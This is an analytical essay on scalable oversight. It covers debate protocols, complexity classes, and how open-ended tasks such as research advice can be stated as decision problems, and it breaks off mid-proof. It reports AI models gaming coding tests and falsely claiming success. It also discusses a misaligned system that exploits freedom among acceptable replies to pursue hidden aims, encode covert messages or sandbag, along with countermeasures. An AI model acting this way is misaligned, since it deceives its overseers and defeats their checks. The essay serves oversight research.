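# Stating open-ended AI tasks as decision problems, so that the cost of human oversight can be analysed

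## What the analysis of oversight needs to know about a task

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too hard to check in full. Researchers design procedures in which AI systems do part of the checking and people supply a small number of judgements. Some also prove theorems about how few judgements are enough. These theorems use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or other resources needed to solve them, and they apply to yes-or-no problems with a definite right answer. People also want AI systems to do many tasks that do not have this form, such as advising on a research programme or judging whether a policy is fair. Before a theorem can apply to such a task, someone has to restate the task as a yes-or-no problem, and how they restate it determines how useful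 the theorem is.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent gets a loose brief, perhaps with a question and some data sources, and returns a paper and its code. It makes many choices that could reasonably have gone differently, and it is supposed to follow unwritten rules, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the whole output directly.

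AI systems learn from whatever their supervisors approve, so careless checking can reinforce bad behaviour. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own figures from spring 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they may not on harder work, and their time is limited. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* describes the same limit when testing what AI can do. Benchmarks undersample tasks that are hard to evaluate, and may therefore overstate how well systems handle long projects.

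### Problems, classes, oracles and reductions

A decision problem is a set of possible inputs, each with a correct answer of yes or no. "Is this whole number prime?" is a decision problem. The number 91 is an instance of it, and the answer is no because 91 is 7 times 13. Formally, each input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the problem is the set L of strings whose answer is yes. The size of an instance, n, is the length of its string.

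Complexity theory studies how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the input size n. It is uninformative about a single instance, because a program could just store the answer for one fixed input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The usual contrast is with exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, which makes the number of steps impractically large even for modest n.

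P is the class of decision problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer, such as whether a number is prime. NP is the class in which every yes has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, whether or not anyone can find the proof quickly. One NP problem is whether a university can fit its exams into ten time slots with no student double-booked. Finding a timetable may take an enormous search, but a finished one is easy to check. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One PSPACE problem is whether the first player can force a win at Go, with a limit on the number of turns. There are exponentially many possible games, but a program can work through them one at a time and reuse the same memory. Everything in P is also in NP, and everything in NP is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe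 that each class is strictly larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a given kind in one step. Theorists use oracles to study how hard one problem would be if the answers to another were available in one step. In the theory of oversight, the human is treated as a judgement oracle. Li and colleagues write this oracle as a function 𝒪 from strings of n bits to {0,1}, where 𝒪(u) is the human verdict on question u. The function is a black box because the theory has no model of how people reach their verdicts, and the analysis counts how often a procedure calls it.

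An oversight reduction is a protocol that settles a large claim by having people check a few small ones. It differs from a reduction in the textbook sense, which is a fast translation that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. Exam timetabling, for example, reduces to graph colouring. Each exam becomes a dot, a line joins two dots if some student sits both exams, and the question becomes whether ten colours are enough to give joined dots different colours. Anyone who can solve the colouring problem can then solve the timetabling problem. In an oversight reduction, the small claim a person checks is usually not equivalent to the large one. AI systems pick the small claim, and the person's verdict bears on the large claim only because of the rules those systems follow in picking it. The guarantee therefore depends on the strategies the systems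 use, and often holds only with a stated probability. An oversight reduction is also meant to save human judgement, while a textbook reduction must run quickly.

### Debate and the 2018 result

Debate is the best-known protocol of this kind. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange can be short because it follows a single line of argument through what might be a vast tree of considerations. The scheme depends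 on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical claim.

"AI safety via debate" examines what debate could achieve in principle by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that outputs one bit. If H answers a question q directly, the procedure covers the problems in P. If one AI system, Alice, may offer a supporting statement x, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) = 1, and the procedure covers NP. If a second system, Bob, may then reply with y, the answer is yes when some x survives every possible y, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all". The paper's theorem is that if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the procedure covers all of PSPACE: for any problem in that class, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives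 the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because every PSPACE problem is already known to be expressible as an alternating formula of this sort, and the debaters' moves fill in the variables.

Suppose, for example, that the question is how many primes there are among the first 2⁴⁰ whole numbers (roughly 1.1 trillion). Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks, and after forty halvings a single number is left. The judge adds and subtracts a few figures and tests that number for primality. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start, since Bob then has no winning reply.

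It is unclear how far these complexity arguments apply to people, since a polynomial-time judge is only a rough model of a human expert with limited time and energy. Irving and colleagues call their arguments "analogies only". Hubinger made the analogy explicit in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which extended it to other oversight proposals. In his definition, a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if the human has some strategy under which any optimal model answers every problem in the class correctly. The human need not be able to verify a given answer, but trusts it on the assumption that the model plays optimally, which no trained model quite does. A commenter on the post added that complexity classes limit how the resources a problem requires grow with its size, whereas humans have limits on the resources themselves. A person can solve a logic puzzle with fewer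 than ten conditions even though the general problem is as hard as anything in NP, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together even though that task is in P.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later removed the theorem's assumption that an honest debater can simulate exponentially many steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) added a count of how much of the debate the judge has to read.

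None of this yet covers a request such as "advise us on our research". The debate game accepts open questions, as the holiday example shows, but the theorem assumes a set L of yes-instances that is fixed before the debate starts, and a judge H that always gives the same verdict on the same transcript. Even in the holiday case, Irving and colleagues get a guarantee of finding the best destination by supposing that the judge can already rank any two destinations, which fixes the right answer. A research team has no such ranking of all the advice it might receive. Several quite different replies could be good, and two respected colleagues could disagree about which is better. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses research advice as the example of an under-specified task "without a uniquely verifiable correct solution". According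 to the agenda, current theorems give no guarantee for problems that have no perfect answer, and a debate about one "could output anything".

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, using vocabulary taken partly from a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks have clear evaluation criteria, meaning that one can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Bowkis and colleagues give the examples of identifying objects in images and drawing a conclusion about what a research paper implies.

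A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't state their criteria. Oversight is harder for what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement about the output is systematically flawed. Their evidence comes from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, despite the lack of evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Later experiments corrected the physicists' earlier judgements, but a person who has to approve an AI system's output this week can't wait for that kind of correction.

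The question "Is this policy fair?" has a yes-or-no form but is still fuzzy. A task can also be crisp without being a yes-or-no question, such as "write a program that passes these tests". Rephrasing a fuzzy task as a decision problem therefore leaves it fuzzy unless the rephrasing also settles what makes the answer correct. Splitting the task into pieces may not make it crisp either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some pieces will still call for judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is to the conclusion it supports, whereas current oversight protocols rely on a single person being able to judge each piece clearly and correctly. They still consider decomposition useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole. Whether research tasks meet that condition is an open question.

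Someone also has to decide which parts of a task have a checkable answer and which are matters of opinion. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined AI systems that had to make this decision themselves while running, with no human designer involved. Giving a panel of models a written decision procedure with worked examples lowered their accuracy from 88.8% to 57.7%, which suggests that vague instructions were not the only reason the systems disagreed. This is only one result, but it is a reason to leave the decision to people for now.

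### What a formalisation has to supply

To bring an open-ended task within reach of the theorems, one has to supply five things.

1. **The question.** It must be answerable by yes or no, and it needs a definite input. For AI work the natural instance is a request together with a proposed output and the evidence for it.
2. **What fixes its answer.** There has to be a fact of the matter before the debate starts. Formal analyses of debate, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes them, write the task as a computation that occasionally asks a human for a judgement, and let those judgements define what is correct. Nobody could afford to run the full process, which then serves only as a reference procedure.
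3. **The size of an instance.** "Few judgements" means few relative to some n, so n has to measure something real about the task.
4. **The leaves and their aggregator.** Leaves are claims small enough for a person to judge directly. The aggregator is the rule that turns the answers to sub-claims into an answer to the claim above them, and Li and colleagues require all parties to agree on it at the outset. It might be "true if every sub-claim is true", or a majority vote.
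5. **The costs to be compared.** If every claim splits into ten, four levels deep, there are 10,000 leaves. A protocol that has people check twenty of them saves a great deal against checking them all, and perhaps nothing against an expert's quick overall impression.

Three examples, one of them already familiar, show where the gaps fall.

In Example A, an AI agent hands over a finished social-science paper with its code, and a person has to decide whether to accept it. Much of the work looks clear-cut, but it involves many small judgement calls about data and method.

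In example B, a research team with the budget for one more experiment asks an AI system which one to run. AISI's list includes this kind of research advice, and Bowkis and colleagues class steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.

Example C is a value judgement. A hospital clinic has more patients than appointments, someone proposes a rule for deciding who is seen first, and an AI system judges whether the rule is acceptable. People may agree on the facts about the patients and still disagree about the rule.

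| | A: the paper | B: the next experiment | C: the appointment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Ready for single claims in the paper; missing for the paper as a whole | Missing: the team asked for a choice among options | Has a yes-or-no form, but "acceptable" has no agreed meaning |
| What fixes the answer | For one kind of claim, Li and colleagues suppose that support from most of the correct published papers would settle it; otherwise missing | Missing: the team will never see how the experiments it passed over would have gone | Missing: doctors, patients and managers may apply different standards |
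| Size | Partly there: one can count pages and lines of code, but the paper also leans on a whole literature | Missing: nobody has listed the possible experiments | Unclear: the rule may fit on a page and govern thousands of patients |
| Leaves and aggregator | Supplied for that one kind of claim: "is this published paper correct, and does it support the claim?", then a majority vote | Missing: people could judge price or likely informativeness, with no agreed way to weigh them | Missing: single patients' cases are possible leaves, but how many bad cases sink a rule? |
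| Costs | Checking every relevant paper against checking a few | No baseline yet | No baseline yet |

Example A is the furthest along, largely because Li and colleagues chose a kind of claim that already has a literature. The gaps in example B depend on one another. We can't work out how many judgements a protocol would save until we describe the judgements that would fully settle the matter, and that description depends on which yes-or-no question replaces "what should we run next?"

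## Choosing the yes-or-no question

The research team in example B asked which experiment to run next, and that can't be answered with yes or no. Several yes-or-no questions are similar to it, but they differ in how much work they take to answer and in how useful a yes would be to the team.

Let x be the request and everything that comes with it, such as the budget and the results so far. Let y be a possible reply, such as "repeat the survey with a control group", together with the reasons for it. Let A(x, y) = 1 if y is an acceptable reply to x, let s(x, y) be the score y deserves, and let y′ ≻ y mean that y′ is a better reply than y. We assume for now that somebody's judgement fixes all three. As before, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

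| Question about example B | Instance | The answer is yes when |
|---|---|---|
| Does good advice exist? | x | ∃y A(x, y) = 1 |
| Is this recommendation acceptable? | x, y | A(x, y) = 1 |
| Does it score at least t? | x, y, t | s(x, y) ≥ t |
| Is it better than that one? | x, y, y′ | y ≻ y′ |
| Is there nothing better? | x, y | ∀y′ not (y′ ≻ y) |

### Why the instance has to contain the output

The first row is the form that complexity theory suggests, since problems in NP are about whether something exists. For research advice the answer is nearly always yes, because a team with money left can nearly always do something sensible, even if that is only repeating its most important result. A program that printed "yes" for every request would therefore be right nearly every time without any human judgement. Even a strong efficiency theorem about this problem would not help the team decide what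 to run.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is a well-known problem of this kind. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies (possibly random ones) from which no player gains by switching alone. Every finite game has one, so the answer to "Does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. Yet *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* gives evidence that in some games players would take prohibitively long to reach one.

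The remedy is to include the reply in the instance and ask about the pair (x, y), where x is the request and y is the reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this in one version of their debate protocol. Alice first proposes a solution, called a witness, and the debate then takes the request and the witness as input. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice has to produce a plan to answer this, justify each step and carry the plan out. The plan and its justification are the witness, and Bob can stop her at any step he thinks is wrong. If Alice loses, this plan has failed, but another plan might still be fine.

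In example A, the instance is the brief, the paper and the code. In example C, the instance must include the clinic's circumstances as well as the text of the rule, because a rule that is fine for routine skin checks could be unacceptable for suspected cancers.

### Building a solution out of yes-or-no answers

If the yes-or-no question leaves out the output, it may still be possible to recover the output by asking many such questions. Complexity theorists have a standard method for this, called search-to-decision reduction. A search problem is to find a solution, and the matching decision problem is to determine only whether one exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their framework for decision problems and, in a single sentence, extend it to longer answers by appealing to this method.

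*Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) explains the method with satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables meets a list of conditions. For example, the variables a, b and c might have three conditions: at least one of a and b is true; if a is true, so is c; a and c are not both true. Suppose an oracle can determine, for any such list of conditions, whether some assignment meets them all.

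1. For the original conditions it answers yes.
2. Set a to false and ask again. The answer is still yes, so a stays false.
3. Set b to false as well. Now neither a nor b is true, the answer is no, and b has to be true.
4. Set c to false. The answer is yes, and the solution is complete.

With n variables this takes n + 1 questions. For a hundred variables that is 101 questions, against roughly 10³⁰ possible assignments.

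The same trick works for every NP-complete problem, as Katz (2011) shows in *Notes on Complexity Theory*. These are the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that every other problem in NP reduces to them. Theorists doubt that the trick works for all of NP, and factoring is the usual example of a likely exception. A fast algorithm can tell that 91 is not prime without finding 7 or 13, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of very large numbers. However, the difficulty of a search can depend on which yes-or-no question the oracle answers. Factoring becomes easy if the oracle instead tells us whether the number has a factor between 2 and k. For 91, it answers yes for k = 10, no for 5, yes for 7 and no for 6, so 7 is a factor.

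For research advice, the closest equivalent of setting a variable is to fix the opening words and ask whether some ending would turn them into good advice. This is a legitimate decision problem, but a poor way to get advice. In satisfiability, each setting leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, with conditions that are still precise, whereas the opening of a piece of advice settles very little. "You should repeat the survey" can still continue "but only if the pilot fails", so the answer stays yes until the reply is almost finished. A person also can't judge an opening without working out how best to finish it, which is the work they wanted to avoid. The method never revises a choice, so a wrong yes can leave an opening that no ending can turn into good advice. If a reply takes 200 choices and each verdict has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is about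 13%. It is simpler to have the AI system write the whole reply and then judge that.

### Acceptable, good enough, or best

The question "Is this recommendation acceptable?" can contain an implicit quantifier, although it looks like the easiest question because none is stated. If "acceptable" means that no serious objection holds up, the question is whether every possible serious objection fails. Debate suits this form well because Bob needs to raise only one good objection.

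The subject of the question also matters. Li and colleagues put single claims from the social-science paper up for debate. But every claim in a paper could be true and the paper could still be unacceptable, because the agent had searched through subgroups for a surprising one. This problem can be caught by asking whether the paper, with its code and the record of how the agent produced it, is acceptable, but not by asking whether each claim is correct.

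Adding a threshold lets a yes-or-no question distinguish degrees of quality. Hadzilacos describes how theorists turn "find the cheapest tour of these cities" into a decision problem by adding a number b to the instance and asking whether some tour costs at most b. The team in example B could let s(x, y) be the probability that the experiment's result changes what they do next, and require at least 30%. A threshold also makes the existence question informative, because "Is there any experiment that scores at least t?" stops being trivial as t rises. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, binary search over t finds the best achievable score in at most seven questions.

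Anyone can calculate a tour's length by adding up its legs, but nobody has a comparable number for an experiment. A team member who puts the probability at 32% today might say 27% next week. When a reply is close to the threshold, a shift of that size can change the verdict, which is one reason to leave borderline cases outside the guarantee.

The question "Is there nothing better?" comes closest to what the team wanted to know, but it is much harder to answer. Suppose a university wants to know how many exams it can hold at the same time without a clash. It can prove that it can hold at least 12 by listing 12 exams, and anyone can check the list. To prove that 12 is the maximum, it has to rule out every larger group. Katz notes that the second problem does not appear to be in NP, because there is no obvious short proof that no larger group exists. Trevisan (2002), in *Notes for Lecture 7*,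 says more generally that "is it true for all" questions do not seem to have simple, efficient proofs.

Example B has the same asymmetry. A no can be proved briefly by naming a better experiment, but a yes is a claim about every alternative. If an experiment involves twenty either-or design choices, there are 2²⁰ possible designs, and checking them one by one would take more than a million comparisons. Each further choice doubles the number. The guarantee that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for debates with a witness covers only solutions that people could have verified by going through a full argument of polynomial length, so it doesn't cover a case-by-case check like this. A yes sometimes has a shorter proof, for example if no other experiment fits the budget, but the team can't count on one.

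The 2018 debate game can handle the extra "for all" in principle, because Bob's move supplies the alternative and the judge compares only two replies. This assumes that Bob finds a better experiment whenever one exists. If he finds none, the team learns something about Bob, but only indirectly about the experiments. A more modest version limits the alternatives to a list. If the list has twelve candidates, eleven comparisons settle whether the recommended one is at least as good as the rest.

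### Comparing two replies

Pairwise comparison doesn't require an absolute standard. A researcher who can't tell whether an experiment deserves 60 or 70 points may still know which of two experiments they would rather run. Seeing a second reply can also show them what the first one left out. In example C, the new rule for allocating clinic appointments can be compared with the current one, and managers have to choose between the two anyway.

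If the question is which of two replies is better, the reply the judge picks may still be bad. For example, a new appointment rule could improve on a terrible old one and still be unacceptable. The verdict also depends on what the reply is compared with, so whoever supplies the other reply has some control over the result.

Preferences can also be intransitive, meaning that they run in a circle. Suppose a judge prefers whichever experiment wins on at least two of three criteria: information, cost and speed. The judge might prefer a survey to interviews because it is more informative and cheaper, interviews to a lab study because they are more informative and faster, and the lab study to the survey because it is cheaper and faster. Each comparison is reasonable, but the answer to "is there nothing better?" is no for all three experiments, because each one loses to another.

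Circular preferences undermine the holiday argument of Irving and colleagues, which relies on the judge's ranking of destinations. Alice can win only if there is a destination to which the judge prefers no other, or ∃y ∀y′ not (y′ ≻ y). When preferences run in a circle, no such destination exists, so Bob wins whatever Alice says and we learn nothing about the options. A knockout contest also fails, because the winner depends on the order of the comparisons. The lab study wins if the survey meets the interviews first, but the survey wins if the interviews meet the lab study first. Numerical scores would solve the problem because they can't form a circle, but someone would then have to decide how much information a gain in speed is worth.

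For example B, I would combine two of the forms. Let K be a list of rival experiments. The question is whether the recommendation is acceptable and no experiment on K is better:

A(x, y) = 1 and ∀y′ ∈ K not (y′ ≻ y).

The team, or a second AI system, should be able to add to K, since a system that wrote its own list of rivals could leave out those that might beat its answer. Example A needs only the acceptability question, because a better paper is always possible, so requiring that nothing better exist would reject every paper. Example C also needs the acceptability question, and can add a comparison with the current rule.

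### What a passing verdict leaves open

Suppose that forty different recommendations would pass. The team then can't tell from the verdict why the AI system picked this one. A misaligned system, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, can pick whichever of the forty serves those aims and still pass every time. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem. In their example, which is very close to example B, a team asks for open-ended advice on which experiments to prioritise, and a deceptive system gives sound advice each time but systematically fails to mention things the team has overlooked. They focus on low-stakes tasks, where no single bad reply is a catastrophe but the harm can build up over many requests.

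The formal version replaces the verdict with a known reward R(x, y) between 0 and 1. The worry is that a system keeps its average reward within a small margin ε of what a near-optimal system gets, and uses the remaining freedom to score well on a secret reward S. In a second version, stated in terms of information, the system hides a message in its choice of reply. If 1,024 replies are equally good, one choice can carry 10 bits, and a hundred such requests can carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of plain text. Roughly speaking, a system that can't send messages this way will also find it hard to pursue S. A stricter question reduces the freedom but seldom removes it, since several replies can tie for best even when the question is "is there nothing better?"

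An obvious fix is to make the system choose at random among the good replies. Rewarding randomness directly doesn't ensure this, because a system can vary details that don't matter, such as variable names in a program, while still controlling the ones that do. Another idea is to pick a random hash function, which scrambles text into a short code, and accept only replies that produce a particular code. AISI points out that a system could reword its preferred reply until it produced that code. A longer code would prevent this, but then honest systems would have no efficient way to find a valid reply either.

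Pfau and Irving propose a zero-sum game instead. Bob chooses a classifier, a rule that flags some replies as "evil", and Alice gives her reply without seeing the rule. Alice wins unless the rule flags her reply and Bob can produce an unflagged reply that scores about as well. She can therefore lose because of a choice that the task left open, but never because of a feature that all good replies share.

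Suppose that computing power is unlimited, the reward is pass or fail, and there are five good experiments. In equilibrium, Bob picks one of the five at random and flags everything else, and Alice recommends each of the five equally often, so she wins one game in five. She would do worse if she withheld one of them. If she never recommended the fourth experiment, for example, Bob could flag everything except the fourth and win every time.

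Random choice among passing replies helps only if enough of them are harmless. Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad reply there is a good one with a similar visible reward, for instance the same reply with a subtle flaw removed. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's replies are good. That is a weak guarantee for any single request, but a stronger one against a plan that needs many bad replies. If a plan needs ten particular replies to be bad, and each is bad independently with probability one half, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

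A commenter on the post thought this made the proposal unworkable. If Bob can use rules that detect wrongdoing, he can presumably also use their opposites, which flag good behaviour. An Alice who would otherwise always behave well then has a reason to behave badly about half the time. The reply was that Bob would do better with finer-grained rules, most of which have nothing to do with safety, and that responses serving many harmful aims at once would look bad and lose reward. The reply included a concession that keeping the total probability of harm low, as high-stakes tasks require, would take a very strong assumption about the available rules. That concession seems right, and it limits the game to the low-stakes tasks that Pfau and Irving started from.

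The same commenter preferred to penalise the system for departing from the way a skilled person would continue the work. This penalty directly discourages strange choices, whereas the game only spreads choices out. But it needs a steady supply of human demonstrations, which is a serious drawback for anyone trying to reduce human effort. A reply in the thread said that it might also limit the system to human ability.

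Another objection, from a commenter, is that a system that withholds advice is just sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. If people compare its reply with one that mentions the overlooked problem, they will prefer the second, as long as they can recognise the problem once they see it. Training could include such comparisons, and the system would then get less reward for withholding advice. The commenter considered other cases more central, such as a reply that does well on everything people can check but contains a deliberate security flaw or quietly spoils the experiment.

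Pfau and Irving answer in a footnote that sandbagging usually means doing badly on a well-defined reward, whereas here the reward stays high. The discussion adds two cases that a comparison may miss. In one, the system can easily find a harmful reply, but nobody can find an explanation of the harm that people would understand. In the other, the harm is spread over many steps, each of which looks fine to a judge who can't see the rest. The commenter accepts that such cases could exist but still holds that the original example is sandbagging.

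The commenter has the stronger argument on that example. If "acceptable" is the only test, incomplete advice can earn full marks, but comparing it with fuller advice exposes the gap. The list K in example B should therefore also provide this comparison, by containing complete rival recommendations with their reasons and not just the names of experiments. Someone still has to write the fuller recommendation, however. If the team has overlooked the problem and the second AI system shares the first one's aims or blind spots, both replies will leave the problem out and the comparison won't reveal it.

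## Deciding what fixes the right answer

"Is this recommendation acceptable?" is a decision problem only if every possible recommendation has a definite answer, whether or not anyone knows it. Arithmetic determines whether a number is prime, but nothing comparable determines whether research advice is acceptable. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, calls this an obvious difficulty for applying complexity theory to AI safety, because the theorems presuppose a mathematical statement to verify. He suggests that turning "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" into mathematics might be 90% of the problem.

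Theorists of debate get round this by formalising how a statement is judged, instead of the statement itself. They define the right answer as whatever a reference procedure, M, would return if run in full. If M^𝒪 denotes M with access to the judgement oracle 𝒪, then x is a yes-instance exactly when M^𝒪(x) = 1. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) interprets M as a plan or set of instructions in ordinary language, and each call to 𝒪 as a question to a person.

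In example A, suppose the paper makes a claim that 300 earlier papers address. M could be the instruction "for each earlier paper, ask an expert whether it is correct and supports the claim; accept if more than 150 answers are yes". M only counts the answers, and all the judgement is in 𝒪. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes the main assumption behind this set-up: M would give a safe answer if it were feasible to run.

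### Problems whose answers people could check

The theorems usually let M read a supporting argument as well. From here on, x stands for the whole instance, including the AI system's reply, and w for an argument in favour of accepting it. A problem L belongs to the class NTIME^𝒪(T) if some procedure M takes at most T steps and

x ∈ L if and only if there is a w of length at most T such that M^𝒪(x, w) = 1.

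The yes-instances are exactly those for which someone could write an argument w that people following fixed instructions could check in T steps. The N stands for "nondeterministic" and, as with NP, T doesn't include finding w. A call to 𝒪 counts as one step, however long the person thinks. For the 300 papers, w could be a list of 151 supporting papers, which would roughly halve the reading.

In the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, T is a fixed power of n, so the reference procedure can be too long for people to carry out, but not exponentially long. Ten thousand judgements may be acceptable, but a comparison with every possible experiment is not.

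The same theorem also requires a no to have an argument that people could check. The class coNTIME^𝒪(T) contains the problems for which this is true, and the theorem covers problems that are in both classes. The claim about the literature qualifies, because a list of 150 papers that fail to support it proves a no. Example B is harder, because a skilled advocate might write one argument for repeating the survey and another against it, and people might accept both. The instance would then have a proof of yes and a proof of no, which the definitions don't allow. M needs instructions that prevent this, such as a rule that w must answer a list of standard objections. Irving likewise treats using counterarguments and training judges as part of designing M, separate from the protocol that saves people from running M.

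### Earlier models

The idea of putting a person inside a model of computation is older than debate. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) defined a complexity model called the human-assisted Turing machine. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer.) The computer does part of the work, and the person does the rest by acting as an oracle that decides certain problems in constant time. Shahaf and Amir used the model to classify typical AI problems so that researchers could measure progress across the field rather than on one problem at a time.

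*Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort* (Crouser, Franklin and colleagues, 2017) built on similar work and wrote the cost of a task as a pair ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H is the number of questions put to the human and Φ_M is the number of steps the machine takes, both as functions of the input. For the claim about the literature, both entries grow in proportion to the number of papers. This is close to the accounting needed for oversight, but in these models the person supplies an ability that the computer lacks, whereas in oversight the person checks a system that may be more capable than they are.

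A moral theory could also fix the right answer, with no need to consult anyone. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) treats theories of right action as posing computational problems, each with a definite input and output, and asks how hard they are to solve. His introductory example is a salad bar. The input is a set of n ingredients and a function v that gives the taste of every combination, and the output is the best combination. Good ingredients can taste bad together, so the obvious method is to consider all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. With 30 ingredients and one second per combination, this takes about 34 years.

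We can turn example C into a clinic's problem by replacing the ingredients with 30 patients, and taste with the benefit of seeing a particular group of them this week. The benefit can depend on the combination, for instance because treating everyone in a household stops them reinfecting one another. If a theory tells the clinic to do the most good, the clinic then faces the salad problem. Its problem is different under a theory based on duties. If the duty is to treat similar patients alike, checking one week's list takes at most 435 comparisons between pairs of patients.

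Stenseke analysed problems from consequentialism (which judges actions by their outcomes), deontology (which judges them by rules and duties) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). Most were intractable, especially when the machine had to satisfy the ideal perfectly, and he concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is a good reason not to write "finds the best possible rule" into M, but the clinic still has to decide which theory to use. The salad problem also takes v as given, and doctors and managers who agree that the clinic should do the most good could still disagree about how much good each appointment does.

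### Four possible references

If we do want people or events to fix the answer, an obvious candidate is a later outcome. In example A, this could be whether the finding holds up when other researchers repeat the study with new data. That would give a definite answer, but it requires a whole new study and may take years. It also leaves out how the agent got its result. An agent that searched hundreds of subgroups may find a real effect by luck.

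In example B, the team can observe the outcome only for the experiment it runs, and even that outcome is a poor measure of the advice. If a recommendation deserves to pass because it has a 30% chance of changing what the team does next, judging it by the outcome will make it look bad seven times out of ten.

An expert panel with a fixed time budget avoids this problem, because it judges the advice on what people knew at the time. For the paper, the panel might be five methodologists who each spend two days on the text, the code and the agent's log, about 80 hours of work in total, and then vote. The answer is definite if M specifies who sits on the panel, what they see and how they vote, and if a second panel would vote the same way. The panel misses anything that takes more than two days to find, such as an error in the original survey data. In example B, it may also miss things that only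 the team knows, such as that one of their instruments is unreliable. Its great advantage is that it is practical to run on a sample of cases and compare its verdicts with those of a debate.

Paul Christiano's "humans consulting HCH" describes a much longer deliberation. A person gets a question and a limited time, say an hour, to answer it. They may pass sub-questions to copies of themselves, who each get an hour and may consult further copies in the same way, which is why the name contains its own abbreviation. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and the sub-questions stop after four levels, the whole tree takes 11,111 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. The idealised version has no limit on the number of levels. It gives a definite answer only if the deliberation eventually settles and there is a fact about what all these imaginary copies would say.

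HCH suits the theory well because M is typically a tree of questions with people answering at the leaves. In example A, the copies could go through every line of code and every cited paper, and in example B they could compare hundreds of designs. But they can't collect new data, they can pass on only what fits in their messages, and they all have the same blind spots.

The reference that takes the least human effort is a written rubric. For the paper, it might require that the code reproduces every table, that the text reports every subgroup the agent tested, and that the control group is suitable. A program can check the first item, but the third still needs a person. A rubric is therefore a version of M that leaves 𝒪 open. It also omits any fault its author didn't foresee, and a system trained on it learns to satisfy the list. In example B, a rubric can require a budget, a prediction and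 a comparison with rivals, but a reply can include all three and still recommend a pointless experiment.

In example A, it seems sensible to combine these. The rubric can serve as M, the panel can answer the items that need judgement, and replications can test some of the verdicts. In example B, I see no better reference than a panel with the team's own information. HCH is useful for proving theorems, but nobody can check a protocol against it.

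### Why the person stays a black box

Whichever reference we choose, the theory treats 𝒪 as a black box. Li and colleagues note that their limits on what debate can achieve depend on this assumption. To avoid it, a protocol might have to read the "code" behind human judgement, which they find implausible, though relaxing the assumption in some other way might help. Crouser and colleagues similarly expect people to remain "(somewhat finicky) black boxes" until scientists understand the brain much better.

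The assumption matters because some powerful theorems fail when a black box is involved. A theorem relativises if it remains true when all the parties can query the same oracle, whatever it is. The theorem IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. IP (interactive proofs) is the class of problems for which a single powerful but untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier by answering its questions. The theorem appears to offer everything that debate offers, with one AI system instead of two.

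The proof works by turning logic into arithmetic:

1. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Replace "a and b" with ab, and "a or b" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The logical formula becomes a polynomial that gives the same results for 0 and 1, but also has a value when a is 7.
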